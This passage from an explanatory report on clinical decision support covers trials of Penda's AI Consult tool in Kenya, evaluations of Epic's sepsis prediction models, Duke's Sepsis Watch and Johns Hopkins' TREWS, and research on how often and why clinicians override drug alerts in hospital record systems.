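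*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) evaluated this version in nearly 40,000 visits at 15 clinics. Penda randomly gave half the clinicians at each clinic access to the tool. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which visits had involved AI Consult, then rated the records of 5,666 randomly selected visits. The table shows the approximate share of visits with a clinically meaningful error from March 2025, after a one-month introduction. The first two columns are calculated from the reported relative reductions and the number of visits needed to avoid one error.

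| Type of error | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the history | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Choosing tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

The tool prevented about one treatment error in every 14 visits, but about half of the visits still contained a treatment error. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis. When two physicians rated the same visit, they agreed only moderately more often than chance on whether it contained an error. The raters saw only the written record, so some of the improvement may reflect better notes rather than better care.

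### Serious warnings left unresolved

Penda's main measure of adherence was the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the last check of any part of the notes still produced a red warning. For comparison, Penda ran the software invisibly for clinicians without access to it. The rate was initially 35–40% in both groups, so seeing the warnings made little difference at first. It later fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others. Clinicians with the tool also learned to avoid some mistakes in advance, and the share of their visits in which a first check came up red fell from 45% to 35%.

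Some of the unresolved warnings were probably wrong. The physicians found a treatment error in 68% of visits left red for treatment, against 34% of those left green. Red was therefore a useful signal, but the physicians judged that about a third of the red visits had no serious treatment error. For the choice of tests, the error rate was around 30% whether the visit was left red, yellow or green, so pressing clinicians to clear every red warning about tests might have led to more testing without better care. These figures include the invisible warnings, so they measure how reliable the warnings were, not how well clinicians chose which ones to ignore.

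Penda raised adherence partly by making the advice easier to follow. Clinicians complained about requests for tests the clinics did not offer and for patient history details they did not routinely collect, so Penda rewrote the model's instructions to prevent such requests. Brilliant Doctor's users had wanted similar changes.

Timing mattered too. In early designs, the software checked the notes only when the patient was about to leave for the pharmacy or laboratory. By then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back, so Penda moved the checks earlier. When many clinicians used the tool at once, responses became too slow to be useful, so engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds. Some clinicians also wrote their notes late, when the patient might already have gone to collect the medicine, so Penda coached them to write during the visit.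 For some, this was a major change in how they worked.

Penda also worked to motivate clinicians. From March 2025, respected colleagues at each clinic coached their peers, and training sessions covered real cases in which a clinician had acted on a red warning and improved the patient's care. Penda told clinicians their individual left-in-red rates and how they ranked against their colleagues. Many were surprised by their ranking.

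The tool reduced treatment errors by only 4% in the first month, which could easily be due to chance, and by 13% afterwards. Penda made many of the technical fixes around the time the coaching began, so the study cannot separate the effects of the two. Even with coaching, clinicians with some of the highest rates of unresolved warnings slipped back towards the end, and Korom and colleagues suspect that they had disengaged.

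Ranking clinicians on such a measure could lead them to clear warnings by editing the notes without changing the treatment, and neither the software nor the physicians who rated the records could detect this.

### The 2026 trial results

Better records and decisions do not guarantee that more patients recover. In the 2025 study, 3.8% of patients whose clinician had AI Consult said eight days later that they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of patients whose clinician did not have it. The difference was not statistically significant, and about 60% of patients had no follow-up data.

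A larger test of patient outcomes appeared in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients at Penda's 16 clinics between April and July 2025. ReachMD reports that it randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to use AI Consult and 51 to use the same record system without it. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. After adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the margin of error ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not establish a benefit. It found no sign that the tool was unsafe.

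The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports that the tool improved the quality of clinicians' notes and recommendations. This made no clear difference to patients, perhaps partly because treatment rarely failed in either group. With only about 200 failures in total, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit.

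Some benefits may also take longer than two weeks to appear. Michigan Public (2026) describes a Nairobi clinical officer, Njeri, who credits AI Consult with helping her notice signs of a heart defect in an infant. She says on any other day she would have missed it and sent the child home. Instead she referred him to a specialist, who confirmed the diagnosis and started him on medication, though he may still need surgery.

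## Sepsis warnings: who is alerted and who can treat

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors treat it with antibiotics and often intravenous fluids, and patients tend to do better the sooner treatment starts.

Many hospitals use software to detect sepsis early. In American hospitals, the warning often goes first to a nurse, who usually cannot prescribe antibiotics. A doctor may already have ordered them by the time she hears about the warning. At Penda's clinics in Kenya, by contrast, the clinician who saw a red warning could change the prescription herself.

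### From score to antibiotic

Epic Systems, whose record software is common in US hospitals, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. The model uses the data in a patient's record to calculate a score from 0 to 100 and updates it every 15 to 20 minutes. Each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert. Epic suggested a threshold between five and eight, and Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's medical centre, chose six.

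*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* points out that an emergency doctor may have 15 to 20 patients and can miss an alert that appears only when she opens the patient's chart. The emergency departments in that study send their alerts to nurses, who open charts more often.

The nurse can take the patient's temperature, pulse and blood pressure and look for signs of infection. If she is worried, she has to find a doctor and persuade him to come. The doctor examines the patient and, if he agrees, orders blood tests and an antibiotic. The pharmacy supplies the drug and a nurse gives it.

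Even a correct warning can fail at two points in this sequence. The nurse may believe it but lack the authority to treat the patient. The doctor has that authority, but a doctor who already suspects sepsis learns nothing from the warning.

### Tests of the original Epic model

In 2021, Michigan researchers published a test of the model on 38,455 hospitalisations, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that the model scored 63% on the accuracy measure that Stevenson and Doleac applied to Virginia's risk scores, where 50% is no better than chance. Epic had reported 76–83%. The researchers attributed the gap to how Epic had defined sepsis when developing the model. It had identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened.

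Scores reached the alert threshold in 18% of hospitalisations, but the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. Its positive predictive value was 12%, so staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

Most of the patients the model correctly identified had received antibiotics in time anyway. Only 183 had not, about one for every 38 hospitalisations with an alert. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports a statement in which Epic replied that the model exists to find patients who are hard to recognise, and pointed to these 183. The defence is reasonable because earlier treatment might have saved some of them. But a nurse looking at an alert cannot know whether her patient is one of them.

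In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) used 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations from 2018 to 2020 to examine how much of the model's apparent accuracy came from scores produced after clinicians had acted. They took the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test that helps show how ill the patient is) as a sign that clinicians had recognised possible sepsis. The table shows how the model's apparent accuracy changed as they excluded later scores.

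| Scores included | Share of sepsis cases found | Share of alerts that were correct | Accuracy (0.5 = chance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 79% | 16% | 0.87 |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 38% | 8% | 0.62 |
| Only those before the first order suggesting treatment | 20% | 5% | 0.47 |

Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of all these hospitalisations, so an alert issued before clinicians had acted was correct about as often as a random choice of patient would have been.

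This is partly because the model's inputs included antibiotics, so a doctor who suspected sepsis and prescribed them could raise the patient's score. In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians placed at least one of the orders before the patient met the formal criteria.

A doctor may order a blood test without having recognised sepsis, so Kamran and colleagues may have excluded some warnings that would have helped. Less information is also available about a patient early in a hospital stay. The performance of a simple comparison model that did not use clinicians' orders also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, which suggests that removing antibiotics from the inputs would not have been enough.

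The problem also appeared outside Michigan. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) reports a median warning time of zero minutes in two county emergency departments. Another study, using data from 2019 and 2020, found that the model seemed to predict sepsis "long after the clinician has recognized possible sepsis", according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds*.

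### Why a correct warning can be useless

Suppose a doctor examines a patient at 2 p.m., suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics. The order enters the record and raises the patient's sepsis score, which triggers an alert at 2.20. The patient does have sepsis, so the alert counts as a success in a standard accuracy test. But it can't speed up treatment, because the doctor has already ordered it. A nurse may still have to read the alert, check the patient and call the doctor, which takes time away from other patients.

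If the doctor dismisses the alert, the hospital may record an override, even though she agrees with the diagnosis and had already acted on it. To reduce such overrides, a hospital would have to change when the alert appears, since more staff or training would not make it useful.

The way researchers date the start of sepsis can hide this problem. Developers often train their models to predict when a patient will meet the Sepsis-3 definition, which combines signs of suspected infection with signs of organ damage. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time seven hours before the patient met the definition. A model that gives four hours' warning of Sepsis-3 could therefore still alert staff three hours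 after clinicians would have started antibiotics. Clinicians reading about a case for a study probably suspect sepsis sooner than they would on a busy ward, so the real gap may be smaller.

### The second version

In 2022, Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model that hospitals can train on their own patients' data. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version and more than 100 organisations were still using the original, according to Epic figures in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026).

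Wong and colleagues tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, and it did better than the original at all four. With the threshold set to find 60% of sepsis cases, 13–26% of the new model's alerts were correct, compared with 7–14% for the original. When the new model identified a case in advance, it was typically before clinicians showed any sign of recognising sepsis. The median lead ranged from 1.4 hours at one health system to 7.1 at another.

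At Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the north-eastern US, researchers ran the new version without showing its scores to clinicians. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) found no drop in accuracy for Sepsis-3 when they counted only scores from before clinicians ordered blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics. When they counted only scores from before the first lactate test, accuracy fell from 0.89 to 0.75, still far above chance. The new model can therefore give doctors information they don't already have, which the original generally failed to do at Michigan.

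Staff would still have to deal with many false alarms. Wong and colleagues calculate that a hospital would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that developed within the next 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would cut the total substantially but would not make each alert more likely to be right. At the threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alarms at Mass General Brigham, the model would have flagged 21% of all visits, and about one in nine of the flagged patients had sepsis.

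Some patients become septic too quickly for the new model. Epic advises hospitals not to rely on its scores in the first hour unless blood count results are available. At Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis met the definition within that hour and had no blood count, so Wong and colleagues excluded them. Their definition of sepsis also required that clinicians eventually ordered cultures and gave antibiotics, so their study can show that the model was faster than clinicians, but not that it finds patients whom clinicians never treat.

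Neither study tested whether patients did better. Dutta and colleagues mention one earlier study in which the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis fell by 44% after a hospital introduced an alert based on the Epic model. That study compared patients before and after the change and used billing codes to identify sepsis. If the new alert made staff more aware of sepsis, they may have diagnosed more of the mild cases, which would have lowered the death rate even if the alert prevented no deaths.

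### Sepsis Watch at Duke

A hospital with better predictions must still decide who should receive them. Duke University Hospital in North Carolina began using its own system, Sepsis Watch, in November 2018. Every hour, it estimates which emergency patients are likely to develop sepsis within the next four hours, according to *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*.

Duke assigned its rapid response nurses, who specialise in patients whose condition suddenly worsens, to monitor these estimates. A nurse passes each warning to the emergency doctor in charge of the patient, who decides whether to start treatment. If treatment starts, the application tracks it until staff complete it, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute.

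Under this arrangement, someone was responsible for getting each warning to a doctor but still could not order the treatment. Nurses were now bringing possible diagnoses to senior doctors, which reversed the usual hierarchy. Some doctors responded with indifference or suspicion. Sarro, a co-leader of the nursing team, says in *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It* that when these doctors asked why the software had flagged a patient, she had no good answer "because it's based on an algorithm".

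*Repairing Innovation* (Elish and Watkins, 2020) describes the nurses' response to this as repair work. The nurses developed their own ways of getting doctors to pay attention to a warning. According to Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair*, they used what they knew about the team's schedules, asked doctors how they were to judge their mood, and drew on their own clinical expertise. A nurse who has looked into the case can discuss the patient's condition with the doctor, even if she can't explain the score.

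The system depended on this work, which a hospital could easily overlook when budgeting for software. Sepsis Watch could be much less useful at another hospital that had no experienced nurses to spare, or where doctors did not listen to the nurses.

Elish and Watkins studied how the system changed people's work, so their research does not show whether it saved lives. Elish also wrote *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) with members of the Duke team, so she was not a complete outsider.

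Some evidence suggests that nurses can help as intermediaries. In *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model*, nurses passed about 55% of the alerts to doctors, and the patients whose alerts were passed on were more likely to get antibiotics promptly. But the nurses chose which alerts to pass on, and they may have picked the patients who looked most ill, whom doctors would have treated quickly anyway.

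### TREWS at Johns Hopkins

Johns Hopkins, a health system in the Maryland and Washington area, built its Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) into the patient record. TREWS puts an icon beside the patient's name without interrupting the clinician. A nurse can check the patient first and refer the alert to a doctor or an advanced practice provider, such as a nurse practitioner, who then records whether the patient has sepsis. The same page shows the reasons for the alert and the sepsis treatments the patient has had.

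Two design choices in TREWS address the problem of timing. Its score does not use antibiotics, so a doctor's prescription cannot trigger an alert as it could with the original Epic model. The designers also delayed each alert until the record showed a sign of organ dysfunction, because doctors wanted to be able to verify a warning when they examined the patient.

Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022), in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, interviewed 20 doctors and nurses at one of the hospitals. None of them fully understood the model, and they did not think an explanation of its logic would change their decisions in individual cases. They trusted it because they had seen it work or because colleagues recommended it. Being able to check a warning at the bedside probably helped too. Several also liked that the system tracked treatment after the diagnosis, so an alert can sometimes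 be useful even when the doctor already knows the patient has sepsis.

Waiting for visible signs of sepsis before alerting a doctor loses some of the time that an early prediction could save. But a doctor who is alerted earlier and finds nothing wrong with the patient has little reason to prescribe antibiotics, and she might only learn to ignore the next alert.

*Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2021) covers the use of TREWS, a sepsis warning system, at five hospitals between April 2018 and March 2020. The system screened 469,419 visits and flagged 31,591, including 82% of the 9,805 that involved sepsis. Clinicians recorded an assessment for 89% of the alerts, and for 73% within three hours. They typically respond to between 6% and 45% of alerts from other systems.

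The 89% figure measures whether clinicians responded to an alert, even if they rejected it. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the patients they assessed and dismissed the other 17,600 or so alerts. Most dismissals appear to have been right, because only about 2,200 of those patients (13%) met the researchers' definition of sepsis.

Those 2,200 patients are still relevant because clinicians had looked at the warning and had the authority to treat them. Henry and colleagues looked for the clearest mistakes among patients with sepsis who had no antibiotic order yet, whose alert a clinician assessed within three hours, and who went on to need a substantial course of antibiotics. Clinicians had dismissed 712 of these 2,463 alerts (29%). They were more likely to dismiss an alert in the evening, at night, or when the patient lacked typical symptoms. Henry and colleagues suggest that busy clinicians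 may have found it faster to dismiss an alert than to deal with it. Clinicians were also less likely to assess a new alert promptly when their unit had received many in the previous 24 hours.

Clinicians can also be wrong to confirm an alert. Only about half of the 10,644 patients whom clinicians confirmed as septic met the researchers' definition of sepsis. The definition may have missed some real cases, but clinicians may also have given some patients antibiotics they did not need. Henry and colleagues could not measure this.

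### Did TREWS save lives?

Among patients with sepsis, the median time from alert to antibiotic order was 1.85 hours shorter when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when nobody did. *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes* (2022), a companion study of 6,877 patients by Adams and colleagues, found that the in-hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower (about 19% in relative terms) when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, after adjusting for differences between the patients.

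These differences are large, but they are between patients whose doctors recognised sepsis quickly and patients whose doctors did not. Every patient in the comparison had an alert. For example, one patient might have a fever, very low blood pressure and an infected wound, and the doctor would confirm the alert within minutes and order antibiotics, as she would have done without it. A second patient might be frail, with several other illnesses and no fever, and die after the doctor dismisses the alert. The difference between their outcomes would appear as a benefit of prompt confirmation, although the first patient gained nothing from the alert.

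In the adoption study, clinicians were more likely to dismiss alerts for patients who were severely ill or lacked the usual symptoms. Researchers can adjust for the severity and symptoms in the record, but not for everything a doctor notices at the bedside. The analysis of antibiotic timing also excluded patients who received no antibiotics within 24 hours of the alert, and some of them may have been the ones most harmed by a dismissed alert.

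Random assignment, as at Penda, would be a better test. The Johns Hopkins hospitals started using TREWS at different times, so researchers could also compare those that had it with those still waiting. Independent researchers would be well placed to do this, because Henry, her colleague Suchi Saria and Johns Hopkins University are all entitled to revenue from Bayesian Health, the company Saria founded, which licenses the technology.

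### Following part of a recommendation

A clinician can confirm or dismiss a sepsis warning, but treatment involves several decisions. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), Sivaraman and colleagues asked 24 intensive care clinicians to think aloud as they made decisions about sepsis using AI treatment recommendations. Some ignored the advice and some trusted it, but clinicians often chose which parts to follow, reject or delay, which Sivaraman and colleagues call negotiation. An adherence rate that counts each recommendation as either accepted or rejected would not capture these partial responses.

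Adam Hart, an emergency nurse in Nevada, told Scientific American (*AI enters the exam room*, 2026) about an elderly woman who had arrived a few years earlier with dangerously low blood pressure. The hospital's software flagged possible sepsis, and the nurse in charge told him to start intravenous fluids, as the hospital's protocol required. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone. Her kidneys were failing, so he feared the extra fluid would end up in her lungs. The nurse in charge told him to give it anyway, and he refused.

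A doctor overheard the argument and ordered dopamine, a drug that raises blood pressure without adding fluid. The doctor accepted that the patient needed urgent treatment but replaced the standard treatment with one that suited her. Sepsis may well have been the right diagnosis, but the protocol was dangerous because it required fluids after a sepsis warning without anyone checking whether this patient could tolerate them.

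Hart had the authority to refuse the fluids but not to order the alternative. If the doctor had not been within earshot, the woman might have gone without treatment for her blood pressure while the nurses argued. This account comes from Hart. The hospital declined to discuss the case but said that AI "supports, not supersedes" the judgement of its staff.

Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California, estimates that about half of the alerts from a central monitoring team are false, yet hospital policy requires bedside staff to assess every one. This takes time away from patients whom nurses already know to be at high risk. Kaiser said that it tests its tools rigorously and that decisions remain with care teams. A false alarm rate of 50% would be much lower than that of either version of Epic's model, but staff can still receive more alerts than they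 have time to assess.

### The BioButton

Nurses at UC Davis Health in California had the time and authority to check on their patients, but the alerts they received gave them little idea what to look for. In 2023 the hospital introduced the BioButton, a small chest sensor, in its bone marrow transplant unit. It continuously measured heart rate, temperature and breathing, and sent an alert when they changed. Melissa Beebe, a nurse on the unit and a union representative, told Scientific American that the alerts were vague and that she often checked and found nothing.

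Before the launch, Beebe and other nurses asked how quickly they would have to respond and how well the sensor would work on different body types. She says managers had few clear answers. The managers told the nurses the sensor could help detect bleeding in the brain, a particular risk for these patients. Beebe objected that the early signs are slurred speech, poor balance and difficulty waking, none of which the sensor could measure. By the time a patient's heart rate and breathing changed, she said, the patient could be close to death.

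UC Davis Health stopped using the BioButton after about a year. According to Beebe, nurses noticed problems in the sickest patients much faster than the device did. The hospital said it stopped because the alerts offered no clear advantage over its existing monitors.

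## Drug and care alerts in hospital record systems

UC Davis could remove the BioButton, but alerts built into a hospital's record system are harder to deal with because there are so many. In the first half of 2023, Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital group, had about 1,500 different pop-up alerts, which appeared 3.7 million times, according to *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*.

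### How an alert fires

Each alert follows a rule with a trigger, such as opening a patient's chart or signing a prescription, and conditions that the software checks against the record. When a doctor orders an antibiotic, the software may compare it with the patient's list of allergies. If it finds a match, it shows an *interruptive* alert, a window that opens over the record and requires a response before the doctor can continue. A *passive* alert, such as a coloured flag beside the patient's name, needs no response.

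Doctors can close some alert windows with a single click. Others are "hard stops", which block the order entirely in some systems and in others let the doctor proceed only after choosing a reason from a menu. Nobody can override an alert that blocks the order, so its acceptance rate doesn't show whether doctors agree with it.

### Why override rates vary so much

Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies in which prescribers overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts. Rates varied widely even among alerts on the same subject, from 56% to 96% for warnings that two drugs might interact and from 2% to 87% for warnings about drugs for older patients.

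These figures can't be used to rank hospitals by how carefully their doctors read alerts, because one hospital may show only the most serious warnings while another shows many minor ones.

Clinicians in different departments can also override the same alert at very different rates. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers a warning for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of certain painkillers. Emergency clinicians overrode 4% of these warnings and rheumatologists 57%. The patients' histories probably explain much of the gap, since a rheumatologist's patient may have taken such a painkiller for years without trouble. Clinicians overrode 60% of the warnings when the patient had taken one before, but about 4% when the patient had not.

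### A blood-pressure alert for kidney patients

In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined an alert that prompted primary care doctors at 15 clinics to treat high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease. It appeared when a doctor opened the chart of a patient whose systolic pressure (the higher of the two numbers) was above 140 that day and had been at least once in the previous two years.

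The window showed why it had appeared and contained two orders that were already ticked, one for a drug and one for a blood test. The choice of drug depended on what the patient was taking. If the patient took neither of the two main recommended types, the order was for a low dose of lisinopril, or losartan if the record listed an allergy to ACE inhibitors, the class that includes lisinopril. The doctor could also request an electronic consultation with a kidney specialist.

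The doctor had to accept, override or defer the alert. Accepting it only moved the orders to a list, like an online shopping basket, where she still had to sign them. She overrode it by choosing a reason from a menu, or deferred it by clicking "remind me next visit". The alert fired 1,243 times in a year, and doctors overrode it 59.6% of the time.

| Response | Share of alerts |
|---|---|
| Override: will repeat the blood pressure measurement | 22.7% |
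| Override: will review chart | 15.1% |
| Override: will discuss with patient | 14.4% |
| Override: will order different dose | 0.9% |
| Override: other reason | 6.5% |
| Deferred to the next visit | 14.6% |
| Neither overridden nor deferred | about 26% |

The three most common reasons, which account for 88% of the overrides, all describe things a doctor does during a visit, but the alert appeared at the start of the visit. By their own account, then, most of these doctors were postponing the decision rather than rejecting the advice.

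The alert was tested in a randomised trial, in which it ran without being displayed to a comparison group of doctors. Doctors who saw the alert placed the recommended orders in 49.9% of cases, compared with 34.6% in the other group, and their patients' blood pressure fell by more. Many doctors apparently closed the window and took the advice later, but the override rate includes these cases as refusals.

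### The five rights

Designers of clinical software often use a checklist called the *five rights*, which Poly and colleagues credit to Osheroff and his co-authors. An alert should bring the right information to the right person, in the right format, at the right time in the workflow, and through the right channel, such as the patient record or a phone message.

Doctors typed 98 comments when they overrode the kidney alert. The table groups some of them by type of objection and shows which right the alert seems to have failed for each type.

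| Objection | Example | Right that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Already handled | "already discussed" | Information |
| Wrong moment | "Never met him yet. This field is too early" | Time |
| Wrong person | "Not PCP" (not the patient's primary care doctor) | Person |
| Patient cannot take the drug | "angioedema to ACE!" (a dangerous swelling) | Information |
| Disagreement | "pt is elderly and within range of SBP <160" | Perhaps none |

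The checklist works well for the first four. In the swelling case, for example, the software would have proposed a different drug if the allergy list had included the reaction. The doctor probably knew something the record lacked, and entering it would prevent the same mistake next time.

Comments that express disagreement fit less well. Samal and colleagues put these under "right information" too, which suits a doctor who wrote that the patient's readings at home were excellent. But a doctor who accepts a blood pressure of up to 160 in an elderly patient may have the same facts as the software and a different target. One doctor wrote only that the patient refused, which fits none of the five categories.

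The five rights also don't cover whether staff have the means to act. An alert can satisfy all of them and still fail because the nurse has no time or the hospital has no bed. With the kidney alert, the researchers confirmed beforehand that the specialists could handle consultation requests, but doctors signed none. Samal and colleagues think the beginning of a visit was a poor time to suggest a referral.

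Finding a better time to show the alert is difficult. The designers considered other triggers, but opening the chart was the only consistent point in every doctor's routine when she could still prescribe. A clinical leader in Boston made a similar complaint, telling Khan and Schnipper that their record system has at least ten ways to look up which drugs a patient has been given, so no single screen is a reliable place for an alert.

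### Reasons chosen from a menu

A doctor who wants to dismiss an alert may choose whichever option is quickest. One comment typed in response to the kidney alert was just "x". Deferring the alert did not require a justification, and Samal and colleagues suggest that some doctors may have used deferral as a workaround. In 18 of the 182 deferrals, the doctor deferred again at the next visit.

Doctors also override some alerts while saying they will follow the advice. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, studied 7,098 alerts at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia. Doctors overrode 92% of them. The most common reasons they gave were "will monitor as recommended" (33%) and "will adjust the dose as recommended" (27%), so in about 60% of overrides, doctors said they would follow the advice.

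"Will monitor" was also among the most common reasons for overriding alerts in the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, but they found no confirmation that doctors had monitored the patients. A doctor who orders a blood test the next morning and one who never follows up can both select that reason. A hospital could tell them apart by checking the patient's record for the test.

### Alert fatigue

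Alert fatigue appears to grow with the number of alerts. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites research by Ancker and colleagues finding that the more alerts clinicians received per patient visit, the less attention they paid to each. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that overriding alerts can become a habit, causing clinicians to miss true ones. Junior doctors probably suffer more from alert fatigue than senior ones, according to *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*.

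The effect of alert fatigue on overrides is hard to measure with surveys. Clej, Fizedean and colleagues (2026), in *Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts*, surveyed 239 nurses at a Romanian hospital and found that alert fatigue was the factor most strongly associated with their intention to override. But the fatigue questionnaire included statements about dismissing alerts without fully reading them, so some of the association came from overlap between the two measures. The researchers also had no logs of what the nurses did.

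Staff also ignore alerts for reasons other than fatigue. Duke used a general early warning score for patients who might suddenly get worse. Nurses ignored its alert 86% of the time, according to *Engaging Hospital Staff to Identify Levers for Adoption of Clinical Decision Support* (Sperber, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026). The nurses said they did not understand how the score worked or how to use it, and some said alerts kept returning for the same patient. Adding the score to the record system changed neither the death rate nor the rate of unexpected transfers to intensive care.

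Dismissing nearly every alert can be sensible. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, reviewers examined 382 alerts for drugs whose warnings doctors often overrode, and judged only 28 (7.3%) clinically relevant. A doctor who dismissed all 382 would have been right more than 90% of the time, but would have missed the 28 relevant alerts.

### How Mayo Clinic found faulty alerts

The Mayo Clinic team first sorted alerts by how often users overrode them and plotted the trends. Eleven of the about 1,500 alerts accounted for nearly half of all overrides. Eight of these had been stable over the six months, with override rates of 86–99%, compared with an average of about 75% for the rest. The team showed the results to a panel of more than thirty people, including doctors, nurses, pharmacists and technical staff, and asked why each alert existed and why people overrode it.

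The worst-performing alert warned that nobody had verified the medicines a patient was taking before admission. It fired about 303,000 times, and users overrode it 99% of the time. Pharmacists and doctors share this check, and the alert fires if a doctor opens that part of the record before the pharmacist has finished. The doctor learns only that a colleague is still working on the list. The allergy alert had the same fault, and users overrode it 98% of the time.

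Another alert, meant to get nurses to request a suicide assessment, fired about 141,000 times, and nurses overrode it 98% of the time. A diagnosis such as depression on the patient's general problem list could trigger it, even if the patient had come into hospital for something else. Nurses also couldn't request the assessment from the alert window. A nurse who agreed with the alert had to close it and make the request elsewhere, so the system may well have recorded her as overriding it.

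Four of the eight alerts existed to meet regulatory or accreditation requirements. One of these flagged missing blood-transfusion paperwork that staff could not complete during the visit that triggered the alert.

The override data did not always show why staff overrode an alert. In April 2023, overrides of an alert about isolating infectious patients rose sharply. Technical staff found no error in the alert's logic. Interviews with clinical staff and managers pointed to several causes, including that Mayo had just stopped requiring everyone to wear masks.

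This method starts from overrides, so it can find alerts that fire too often but not ones that fail to fire when a patient needs them.

Fixing an alert can take months even after staff know it is faulty. Committee members told Khan and Schnipper that they feared a missed case or an inspector's citation more than an unnecessary alert. One said that managers do not trust clinicians to do the right thing without a pop-up. The information systems staff member admitted that the team had neglected to check whether existing alerts were working.

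### Were the overrides justified?

Researchers judge whether an override was appropriate by having pharmacists or doctors read the patient's record and compare the decision with agreed criteria. Across the studies in Poly and colleagues' review, the share of overrides judged appropriate ranged from 29% to 100%. Reviewers within each study usually agreed, so careless judging is unlikely to explain the wide range.

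*Evaluation of harm associated with high dose-range clinical decision support overrides*, summarized on the US government patient-safety site AHRQ PSNet, found that reviewers approved of almost 90% of overrides of high-dose warnings in intensive care. EHRIntelligence reports that doctors at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston overrode all of the roughly 42,000 kidney-related drug alerts it covers for inpatients. Reviewers judged 90.5% of the overrides appropriate when the alert advised a different dose, and 76.5% when it advised avoiding the drug.

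Reviewers reached nearly the opposite conclusion about overridden alerts for outpatients taking drugs that can damage the kidneys. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* examined 300 overrides, of which 29.4% were appropriate, according to Poly and colleagues. By design, the sample included many overrides by the prescribers who overrode alerts most often, so the appropriate share may be higher among other doctors.

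*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* also sampled clinicians who often overrode alerts, in primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals. Reviewers judged 338 of 496 drug-interaction alert overrides (68.2%) appropriate. The other 158 left patients at greater risk of harm, including a sharp fall in blood pressure (45 cases), serotonin syndrome, which is a potentially fatal drug reaction (34), and heart damage (26).

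Many alerts need no new action because the doctor has already dealt with the risk. *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients* found that only one alert in eleven justified action before the patient's next regular visit. The rest were irrelevant or described a risk someone was already managing. But prescribers had taken no action in the cases that did need it, and the researchers could not tell why.

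Only five of the 23 studies in the 2020 review looked at harm to patients. In one intensive care study, possible or definite harm from drugs followed 16.5 of every 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 of every 100 appropriate ones. EHRIntelligence reports five cases of harm at Brigham and Women's, four of them after inappropriate overrides. Poly and colleagues also describe a patient with a recorded reaction to vancomycin, an antibiotic. The doctor overrode the alert on the grounds that the patient had tolerated the drug before, and the patient developed a rash.

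These reviews depend on the record, and several accepted "will monitor" as a good reason to override an alert. If nobody did the monitoring, the reported share of appropriate overrides is too high.

### Removing and sorting alerts

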